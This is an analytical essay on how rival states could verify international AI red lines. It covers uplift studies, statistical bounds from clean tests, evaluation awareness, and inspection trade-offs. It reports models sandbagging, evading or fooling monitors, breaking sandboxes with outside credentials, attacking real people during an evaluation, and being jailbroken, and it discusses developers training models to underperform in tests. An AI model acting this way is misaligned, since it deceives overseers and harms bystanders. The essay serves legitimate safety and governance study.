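For a red line between states, the bare model seems more relevant than the product with its safeguards. Safeguards protect the public from a developer's customers, but they don't restrain the developer or a government that can order it to switch them off. A Chinese official worried about American hacking has little reason to care how often Astra refuses requests from the public. If the Beijing line applies to bare models, at least two American models already appear to breach it. If it applies to products, OpenAI could argue that it complies, but the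 rival state would have to trust that the unprotected version stays secure and that nobody removes the safeguards by further training.

### Measuring help with weapons

The weapons line forbids a system to "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, so testers have to measure how people perform with the system's help. In an uplift study, they give the same task to two groups. One may use the AI system, and the other has only ordinary sources such as the internet. The difference between their results is the uplift. The volunteers work on partial or harmless tasks that call for skills similar to those used in weapons design, and experts judge how much the results reveal about people's ability to design a real weapon.

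AISI ran such a comparison by asking people with no scientific background to write a protocol, a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

An odds ratio of 4.7 doesn't show how many more people would succeed, because that depends on the success rate without AI. If 20 percent of the internet group would succeed, their odds are one to four, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54 percent. If only 2 percent would succeed, the same ratio gives about 9 percent. One government could call the second result a rise of seven percentage points, and another could call it a more than fourfold increase. A treaty would need to specify the measure as well as the threshold.

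It would also need to specify what the comparison group, which works without the new model, may use. If that group may use last year's open-weight models, the uplift from each new release can look small even when novices can do far more than they could several years earlier. Two states that wanted a stable red line might therefore agree to compare what novices can do with each model to what they could do with only a search engine.

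Success on a test task is also only partial evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. AISI graded protocols on a ten-point scale, treated those below five as infeasible, and had some carried out in a laboratory to check the scale. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These results are better evidence of real ability, but someone who wants a weapon must also obtain materials, avoid the police and complete many more steps. Negotiators would still have to rely on expert judgment about how much the tested step matters.

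Companies set thresholds for this risk in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's have centered on whether a model would significantly help someone with basic technical training produce a biological or chemical weapon. Participants in The Future Society's session suggested that regulators start by measuring whether companies keep to these commitments. This would be a practical first step within one country. It would be less useful to a rival state, because each company interprets its own threshold and can rewrite it, and because "significantly" is no more exact than "substantially".

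As with cyberattacks, the answer depends on whether the volunteers use the model with its safeguards. AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find a way to extract answers on biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A definition could use this time as its measure and count the line as crossed if a skilled team gets through the safeguards within an agreed number of hours. The OECD post sets a stricter standard, under which systems have to behave safely for essentially all human inputs, including those meant to trick them. None of the systems AISI had tested would meet that standard.

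### Catching a system that hides its ability

The deception line covers systems able to "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators about the other four lines. The most testable form is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation. Researchers can recognize this only if they know what the model can do, so they instruct or train a model to hide an ability they know it has, then check whether their monitors detect the sandbagging.

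AISI has confirmed that models, even open-weight ones several generations old, can subtly hide abilities when prompted to. Its detectors, which read signals in a model's internal activity, worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model doing a longer task with tools. Monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning also did worse there, perhaps because deliberate failure was hard to distinguish from honest mistakes.

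Under the Beijing wording, some of these models may already be over the line, since they can sandbag when asked. Under a propensity version there would have been no breach, because AISI had not yet detected a model that sandbagged without instructions, though it is hard to say how much such a finding proves. Negotiators might do better to use the gap between a model's score on a dangerous task and its score after extra training to do its best. A large gap across many tasks would show that the original scores were misleading. It would not show whether the model had held back on purpose, but a treaty might reasonably not require proof of that.

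### Limiting computing power instead

Some of these difficulties may come from the Beijing list itself. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues find the list somewhat ad hoc and derive four lines from an analysis of how an AI failure could grow into a catastrophe. One would stop AI systems from changing the operating rules of essential infrastructure, such as energy or healthcare, unless human operators authorize it. An inspector could check this more easily than the Beijing line on "power and influence", since a utility can record every rule change. Their theory gives better reasons for the lines, but the lines are still ambiguous. For each one, Zeng and colleagues note what still needs refining, including the meaning of "critical decisions" and which technologies fail to benefit humanity.

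A more drastic solution is to restrict something countable instead of behavior. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that warns of human extinction from AI, has proposed a treaty that limits the computing power used for training. This total is easy to calculate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in thirty days.

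A limit that can be checked by counting chips allows inspections much like those under the INF Treaty. Inspectors don't have to run the model or agree on what power seeking means, and they can act before a dangerous ability exists.

However, computing power is only loosely related to what the red lines are meant to prevent. The Llama model in the Fudan experiment has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training this one took at least 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models pose a systemic risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A cap at that level would have permitted this model, which could copy itself, while a cap at 10²⁴ would have prevented it along with many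 useful models that nobody regards as dangerous.

The relationship between computing power and ability also weakens over time. Participants in The Future Society's session warned that more efficient algorithms could undermine rules based on computing power. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after two years a training run at the limit would produce what once took nine times as much. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the same line. Better scaffolding also adds ability without further training. In two weeks of work on scaffolding, AISI raised one model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. A cap on future training also doesn't restrict finished models, such as the two that solved Zero Energy.

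In Beijing, IDAIS gave computing power a smaller role. The signatories outlined a registration scheme for models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, while the red lines would still apply to what the systems do. Inspectors could then use the amount of computing power to decide which models to test, although small models like the two from the Fudan experiment might go unregistered.

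## What does a clean test result show?

If the model that inspectors chose behaves well in every run of the agreed tests, they know only that it doesn't misbehave often under those conditions. If it breaks into a computer that its instructions put off limits, and a person confirms this from the logs, it has crossed the red line.

They can calculate how often it might still misbehave. Suppose that a model breaches the line in a fraction *r* of runs, and that the runs are independent. It gets through one run cleanly with probability 1 − *r*, and through *n* runs with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

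(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 3,000 clean runs, inspectors can rule out with 95 percent confidence a breach rate above about 0.1 percent. A model that handles a million runs a day could still breach the red line up to about 1,000 times a day.

| Clean runs | Highest breach rate not ruled out | Breaches a day at a million runs | Chance of missing a model that breaches once in 10,000 runs |
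|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | practically zero |

The last column matters to a state considering a breach because it helps determine the probability of detection. The earlier detection example assumed a test that exposes a forbidden model seven times in ten. A test of 3,000 runs does this well only if the model breaches the line in at least about one run in 2,500. Larger tests are affordable when each run is a short question, but not when it is a long task. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and three million runs would cost about $500 million.

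The bound also assumes that testers notice every breach. AISI described its counts of cheating in its evaluations as lower bounds because its automated monitor might have missed some cases. If a monitor catches only a share *s* of breaches, the bound becomes 3 / (*s* × *n*), so a monitor that misses half of them doubles the rate that the test can't rule out. Monitors also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags one run in 10,000 would flag a compliant model in about a quarter of 3,000-run tests, so people need to check the record before treating a flag as proof.

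### Forecasting rare behavior

Serious incidents can be much too rare for an ordinary test to find. After four incidents in which its Claude models had access to the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed them and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts. A random sample of 3,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 1 in 770 chance of including any of the four. But all four happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, where a configuration mistake left the internet connection open. Testers who knew to look there would have found them much sooner.

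*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that relies on this kind of concentration. The researchers estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a forbidden answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They either sample many answers to the same prompt or read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. A prompt that the model refuses almost every time may still work once in ten thousand attempts. The researchers then rank the prompts by this probability and examine how the highest values change as the number of prompts grows.

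They found that the logarithm of the highest probabilities shrinks toward zero following a power law as the number of prompts grows. Suppose that testers try 1,000 prompts. The ten most effective, or one in 100, each work at least once in a million attempts, and the single most effective works once in a thousand. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 has halved the exponent, in powers of ten, from −6 to −3. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the most effective prompt among 10,000 would work about 3 percent of the time, and the most effective among 100,000 about 18 percent. Testers who had tried each of their 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen none of them work.

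Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the share was 72 percent, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no instruction in the test had yet made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful.

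A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), applies similar estimates to queries nobody has tried yet. If a share *F* of queries falls below some level of danger, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries reaches that level is 1 − *F*ⁿ. For example, if 99.99 percent of queries fall below it, the chance that at least one of 10,000 new queries reaches it is about 63 percent.

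These methods let inspectors learn much more from a moderately sized test, but they have not been shown to work at the scale of a popular service. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for query volumes up to a thousand times larger than the test, while a popular service handles billions of queries a day. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it does on a long task. Above all, the forecasts assume that real queries resemble the test queries.

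### Tests unlike real use

The 3/*n* bound has the same limitation, since it covers only the kinds of tasks in the test. Suppose a model breaches a line only when it works on a bank's network, and then once in 100 runs. If such work makes up one run in a thousand, a million runs a day would produce about ten breaches. A test without any banking tasks would stay clean however long it ran. Repeating similar tasks doesn't help much either, because 3,000 runs of the same ten scenarios show only how the model behaves in those scenarios.

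People who want a model to misbehave make the mismatch worse. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* points out that jailbreaks come from deliberate search, not random error. A statistical bound from ordinary queries therefore isn't enough. A model that fails on one prompt in a billion can look very safe in testing, but once someone publishes that prompt, others can use it to make the model fail.

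Developers can reduce the mismatch by drawing on real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal deployment, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers try to make the model fail. A rival's inspectors would have much less information. They can guess how the public uses a chatbot, but not which tasks an intelligence agency gives its own copy, and those are the tasks they would most want to test.

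### Weak elicitation

A test for an ability can also come back clean because the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. AISI raised scores with two weeks of work on scaffolding, so a low score may not last, and testers can't know in advance how much another two weeks would add.

Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows why a clean result can be hard to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a trial in which teams worked with the model on scientific scenarios, including one on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that the model is still some way from a dangerous level of ability. But the teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic said came from the products and tools around the model, not necessarily the model itself, so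 a better-equipped team might have scored higher. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's next biology threshold, but described close judgments of this kind as ultimately "a function of vibes".

Small numbers of runs add to the uncertainty, so a dozen failures are weak evidence that a model complies with a capability line. If a model fails to take over a simulated network twelve times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent. At that rate, someone who ran the model ten times would have about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the ten runs would cost less than $1,700 at the $168 per run mentioned above.

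Testers can try harder to bring out an ability, for instance by searching for prompts that elicit it or by fine-tuning the model on the task. Jones and colleagues note that such searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. Finding very rare failures hardly matters for a capability line, because a government that wanted the ability could run the same search. Missing failures is serious, because inspectors have to try about as hard as the best-resourced user would.

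### Models that suspect a test

The most difficult case is a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, is now common. On December 2, 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its pre-release tests of models. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and neither shows that the model changed its behavior.

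*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affected its choices. After an automated audit of the model's behavior, an investigator with tools for reading its internal activity reviewed each transcript. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

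These figures aren't directly comparable with AISI's 96 percent, which counts any consideration of a test, or with the 29 percent that the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites for a model from April 2026. Within Anthropic's series, though, the newest model scored clearly highest. The series doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema's post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either.

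That gap makes Anthropic's other results harder to interpret. The company also tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. The drop from Mythos 5 may reflect better training, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledged makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognized the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's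 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96 percent of runs, only 120 of 3,000 clean runs are informative, and its breach rate when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as 2.5 percent, or 25,000 breaches a day at a million runs a day. If suspicion changed its behavior in 43 percent of runs instead, 1,710 runs would be informative and the upper bound would be about 0.18 percent. The actual rate could be much lower than either figure, because a model may suspect a test and still act as it would anywhere else.

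A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Rival states would need to agree on this in advance, because a developer accused of a breach could otherwise reply that the model had acted that way only because it thought the situation was simulated.

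Chinese and Western scientists already agree that the problem is serious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls abilities and behaviors that undermine human control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and asks for research on evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. The group behind the paper included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and its steering committee included Russell, Bengio, Yao and Zhang. In one set of tests, AISI found that every model it examined could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when prompted to do so.

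### Why deception spoils the other evidence

A clean test result is informative only if a system in breach would have been less likely to produce it. The red line on deception is the hardest to verify, and verifying the others depends on it.

Suppose that a verifier starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a rival's model crosses the line on cyberattacks. Its test catches 90 percent of models that do and never accuses one that doesn't. If no model hides its ability, a clean result lowers the verifier's suspicion to

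(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 percent.

Suppose half of the models in breach would hide their ability perfectly. A clean result lowers the probability that a model is in breach only to about 12 percent. Further tests of the same kind, however many, can't bring it below 11 percent, because they catch only the models that don't hide their ability. Testing directly for deception has the same limit, since it catches only the models that deceive clumsily or some of the time.

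AISI studied cases in which a model's earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. In 65 percent of these cases, the reasoning of Anthropic's Mythos Preview didn't match its actions, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two earlier Claude models. This measure picks up models that reason about sabotage but present their work as harmless. AISI was uncertain about the cause, and it could detect the mismatch only because it could read the model's reasoning.

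So far only the model could be deceptive, but between rivals the developer may be too. A government that wanted to keep a forbidden ability could have its developers train the model to underperform in tests. Models can already underperform when prompted, and in December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting it. A hostile developer would be a tougher opponent than a model that hides its ability by itself, because the developer knows which tests the treaty prescribes, can check beforehand whether the model passes them, and can try again if it fails.

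Even an honest developer can produce a milder version of this by accident. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has only taught its models to do well on the safety benchmarks it reports. Companies also don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute, so she worries that people are talking about third-party auditing before the science can support it.

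### Evidence beyond behavior

One response is to use interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internal activity what it represents and why it acts as it does. An online textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, argues that a test of propensity is more convincing when the model's behavior and internal mechanisms show the same pattern. Anthropic's 43 percent figure is an example of internal evidence, because the method behind it can detect suspicion that the model never states.

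The same readings might help answer the objection about awareness. Testers could compare how often a model misbehaves when the readings show that it suspects a test and when they don't. If the rates were similar across many kinds of task, awareness would matter much less. Researchers call this consistency evaluation invariance, and Anthropic's guidelines for Claude include it as an aim. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion probably also offer the most tempting opportunities to misbehave. But invariance seems a more realistic goal than a capable model that never notices a test.

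Interpretability is also a young science. As with AISI's sandbagging detectors, methods that work on small models may not carry over to larger ones, and someone still has to judge what a reading means. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but it may become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. These methods also require access to the weights or to the model's private reasoning, which a developer would be reluctant to give a rival state.

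A second response is to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview suggests what such a case can include. Besides tests, Anthropic considered how people use the model, its own experience with earlier models and its monitoring of training. It also assessed whether the model could reason without writing its thoughts down, keep secrets, or act carefully and decisively. If a model is too poor at these things to carry out a deception, the developer doesn't need to know whether it would try. That argument weakens as models improve, and a model that underperforms on purpose could make it look stronger than it is.

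Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what a developer would need to show about whether a model tries to undermine its own developers:

1. Training didn't reward such behavior.
2. Strong evaluations found no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect reasoning aimed at it.

Only the second claim rests mainly on tests of the finished model. To check the others, outsiders would need the training records, logs of internal use and evidence that the monitoring works. Apollo, which evaluates models for developers, argues that evaluators need deep and lasting access to do this. An inspector given only the finished model and a week to test it could check little beyond the second claim.

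Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached a similar conclusion about tests between states in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Even if a verifier could be sure of testing the right model, and both sides' secrets were safe, they thought the science of evaluation might be too immature to verify many important properties.

The OECD.AI post considers whether developers could prove that their systems will not cross a red line. For many current systems based on language models, its answer is "probably they cannot". It gives two reasons. First, nobody understands the internal workings well enough to make a quantitative statement with high confidence. Second, if someone did, the analysis would probably show that the system does cross the line, because developers train these models to imitate people, and people do many of the things that the red lines forbid.

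The post compares AI with nuclear power, where operators must show an extremely low probability of failure before they start a reactor. Operators can't do this by running thousands of reactors and counting accidents, so they analyze the design and the ways each part can fail. The post argues that regulators should demand a rigorous safety case for AI, even if nobody yet knows how to write one, and that developers should move to designs they can verify. Applied strictly today, this standard would probably halt the leading developers in both the United States and China. The two governments could therefore adopt it only if they were willing to accept a pause, and each would still have to confirm that the other country's developers had stopped.

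## What does a state risk by letting a rival test its models?

Apollo Research's list assumes that evaluators can read a developer's training records and its logs of internal use. A government might accept such evaluators from its own country but refuse them from a rival, because anyone with that access learns far more than whether a model complies.

### A floor and a ceiling on access

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that many attempts to limit weapons have failed because monitoring has to meet two requirements at once. It must reveal enough that a state expects its rival to notice cheating, but not so much that the rival can use what it learns to win an arms race or a war. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two states keep arming, although both would be better off with a limit.

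In their model, a state that has promised not to arm can secretly invest in weapons at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds within one round with probability λ. Success gains the state an amount *G*, compared with what it would have if its rival caught and punished it. Monitoring exposes an unfinished attempt with probability τ. The agreement saves the two sides an amount *S* by sparing them an arms race or a war, and the cheating state can lose at most that much when the agreement collapses. Leaving out the discount on later gains, the state keeps its promise if

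[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

The bracket is the chance that the breach comes to light, either because it succeeds and the state shows off its new weapon or because monitors notice it first. With invented values of λ = 0.2, *G* = 20, *k* = 1 and *S* = 5, the right side is 3, so τ must be at least 0.5. A forbidden AI model probably requires a higher τ, since its owner may prefer to keep quiet about it. If only monitoring could reveal the model, the bracket would shrink to τ, and the minimum τ would rise to 0.6.

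The inspecting state's temptation to exploit what it sees limits how intrusive inspections can be. Suppose a working agreement is worth 100 to the two states together, and the inspected state could secure 33 by expelling the inspectors and arming. The agreement then survives only if the inspecting state could get no more than 67 by exploiting what it has seen. More intrusive inspections increase what it could get. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections leaked nothing useful, the two states could always find a workable agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

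Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to fear for Saddam Hussein's survival. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also guarded him, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and Washington was helping his opponents. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that won't open its AI models might also be either in breach or merely afraid, so its refusal is good evidence of a breach only if it had already agreed to that access.

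Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections because they would have revealed its weakness to France. Its naval minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit large warships, because spies and journalists could see them under construction.

The INF negotiators found a level of access that both sides could tolerate. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. It later asked for access to a single Soviet production site and devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the details of permitted ones.

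### Why AI is a hard case

Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and economies use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the plants are separate from most other industry, so inspectors who visit one see little else of value. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems are widely used, and their military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and found almost no agreements in it.

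In "Dual Use Deception", Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect AI to fall in the "dead zone" of arms control, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much. They call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. But they are writing about limits on military AI, and most of the Beijing red lines would apply to every system. Inspectors who find that a system copies itself without permission don't need to know whether a hospital or an army uses it. Telling uses apart is still a problem for the line on cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in.

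The other half of the argument, which applies to all the red lines, is that a model's abilities can't be physically separated. Managers of a missile plant can close a door between the banned product and the permitted one, but one set of model weights holds the coding skill that a company sells, the hacking skill that inspectors look for and whatever abilities the army uses.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviors instead of capabilities by watching the effects of what a rival does. This would suit a red line on how AI is used and would avoid inspections altogether, but a state could respond only after the damage was done.

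### What each level of access gives away

| What the tester gets | What it can learn about compliance | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the public service | How the product behaves for customers | Material for training a copy, and prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| Answers from the bare model | What the model can do without safeguards | Worked examples of the dangerous skill |
| Internal activity and private reasoning | Whether the model suspects a test or holds back | Design and training methods, and better material for a copy |
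| The weights | Almost anything a test can bring out, including after fine-tuning | The model itself, for good |
| Training records and data centers | Whether the declared training took place | Data, hardware and security arrangements |

Even the first row carries a risk, because of distillation. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy gains part of the strong model's ability for much less than the original cost to develop. It can learn only what the answers show, so a copy of a service that refuses hacking requests should be weaker at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for one Chinese model's poor cyber results.

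A treaty test would remove that protection. Inspectors checking a capability line would want to test the model with its safeguards off, and would keep a record of what it did. British and American testers allow a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt to attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, so ten attempts could leave a record of up to a billion tokens. A rival would want that record for fine-tuning because it would consist of attempts to carry out a complete attack, even though much of it would probably be repeated input and Meta trained its Llama model on 15,000 times as much text.

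A tester looks for weaknesses in the same way whether it means to report them or exploit them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models, has a program that keeps generating attacks until it finds one that works on a particular model. The attacks try to hijack an AI agent, for instance through instructions hidden in an email. A rival permitted to run a similar program could report some of the weaknesses it found and keep the most useful ones secret.

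Testers who can read a model's internal activity may work out how its developer built and trained it. They would probably learn even more from the private reasoning that developers hide from customers, since a rival could train a copy on the steps as well as the answers. A rival that has the weights does not need to train a copy. It can run the model on its own chips, remove the refusals and search for attacks that also work on the copies its owner is still using. The owner could not get the weights back, even if it were later found to have complied.

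Letting a rival test unreleased models also reveals how far ahead a state is. Rivals can already estimate this from public models. CAISI put one Chinese model eight months behind the best American ones (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The AI newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the UK's AISI, looking only at cyber skills, found that two recent open-weight models performed like closed ones from four to seven months earlier. These estimates leave out unreleased models, and filling that gap could be dangerous. A rival that learned it was far behind might race harder or steal the model, and one that learned it was ahead might see less reason to accept limits.

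### What the tester gives away

The state that brings the tests also takes a risk. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that some evaluations include techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model on dangerous tasks, and that a developer could use the same techniques to improve its product. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and later became part of some models' standing instructions.

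The test questions can be secret. A tester has to know which step in making a pathogen is hardest to ask whether a model could help with it. A realistic test of attacks on a power grid may require detailed knowledge of the tester's own grid. Bucknall and colleagues add that a good test of a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure their progress.

Tests also lose their value once a developer has seen them, because the questions can end up in its training data. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on two programming tests. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 87 percent on a public test, and they scored 42 and 61 percent on one that CAISI keeps private. The private test is also harder, so familiarity with the public questions may explain only part of the wider gap, but a careful tester will want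 private tests.

CAISI could use its private test safely because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so the developer, Z.ai, never saw the questions. With a closed model, either the developer receives the questions or the tester receives the weights, unless a technical arrangement can keep each side's secrets from the other.

### Testing a rival without its permission

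American officials have tested Chinese models in this way since at least September 2025, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in their work.

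CAISI went on to test Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, then DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. In July 2026 it joined Britain's institute to examine Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the results. One test gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. On The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5.

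K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. For a capability red line, that single success matters more than the average. The network had no defenders and had a path deliberately built in for attackers, so the result doesn't prove that K3 could do serious damage. But it shows that two Western governments could investigate a Beijing red line in a Chinese model without anyone's consent.

While K3 was available only through a hosted service, the way it was hosted limited the two institutes to a selected set of cyber tests. Import AI quotes the British institute's plan to run its usual, broader comparison once the weights were public.

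Chinese researchers can do the same with American models that they can download. The Fudan team that studied self-replication used Meta's Llama, for example. But the strongest American models are closed, so Chinese testers can reach them only through the public service, with safeguards on, while American testers can download most of the best Chinese models. Moonshot does publish comparisons with American models. In a launch announcement, it reported scores on a test of coding agents of 65.7 percent for its Kimi K3.1 Pro, 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but these scores don't measure whether a model crosses red lines.

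The other side might not accept such results. When CAISI published its DeepSeek findings, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's instructions come from a plan for American leadership in AI and refer to "adversary" systems. One of its measures counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Beijing would be very unlikely to accept an American agency's list of such narratives.

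A Chinese official could also object to CAISI's choice of settings. CAISI tested the abilities of several American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but tested their safety with those filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's service, so that model had only its trained-in refusals, and CAISI acknowledges that the safety results might have differed with the service. Each setting is reasonable for its purpose, but the American safety scores are of little use for a red line between states because the developer can remove the filters.

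CAISI's testing also shows signs of fairness. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's own results before relying on Z.ai's setup, and it used a prompt from Z.ai. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, and it later reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

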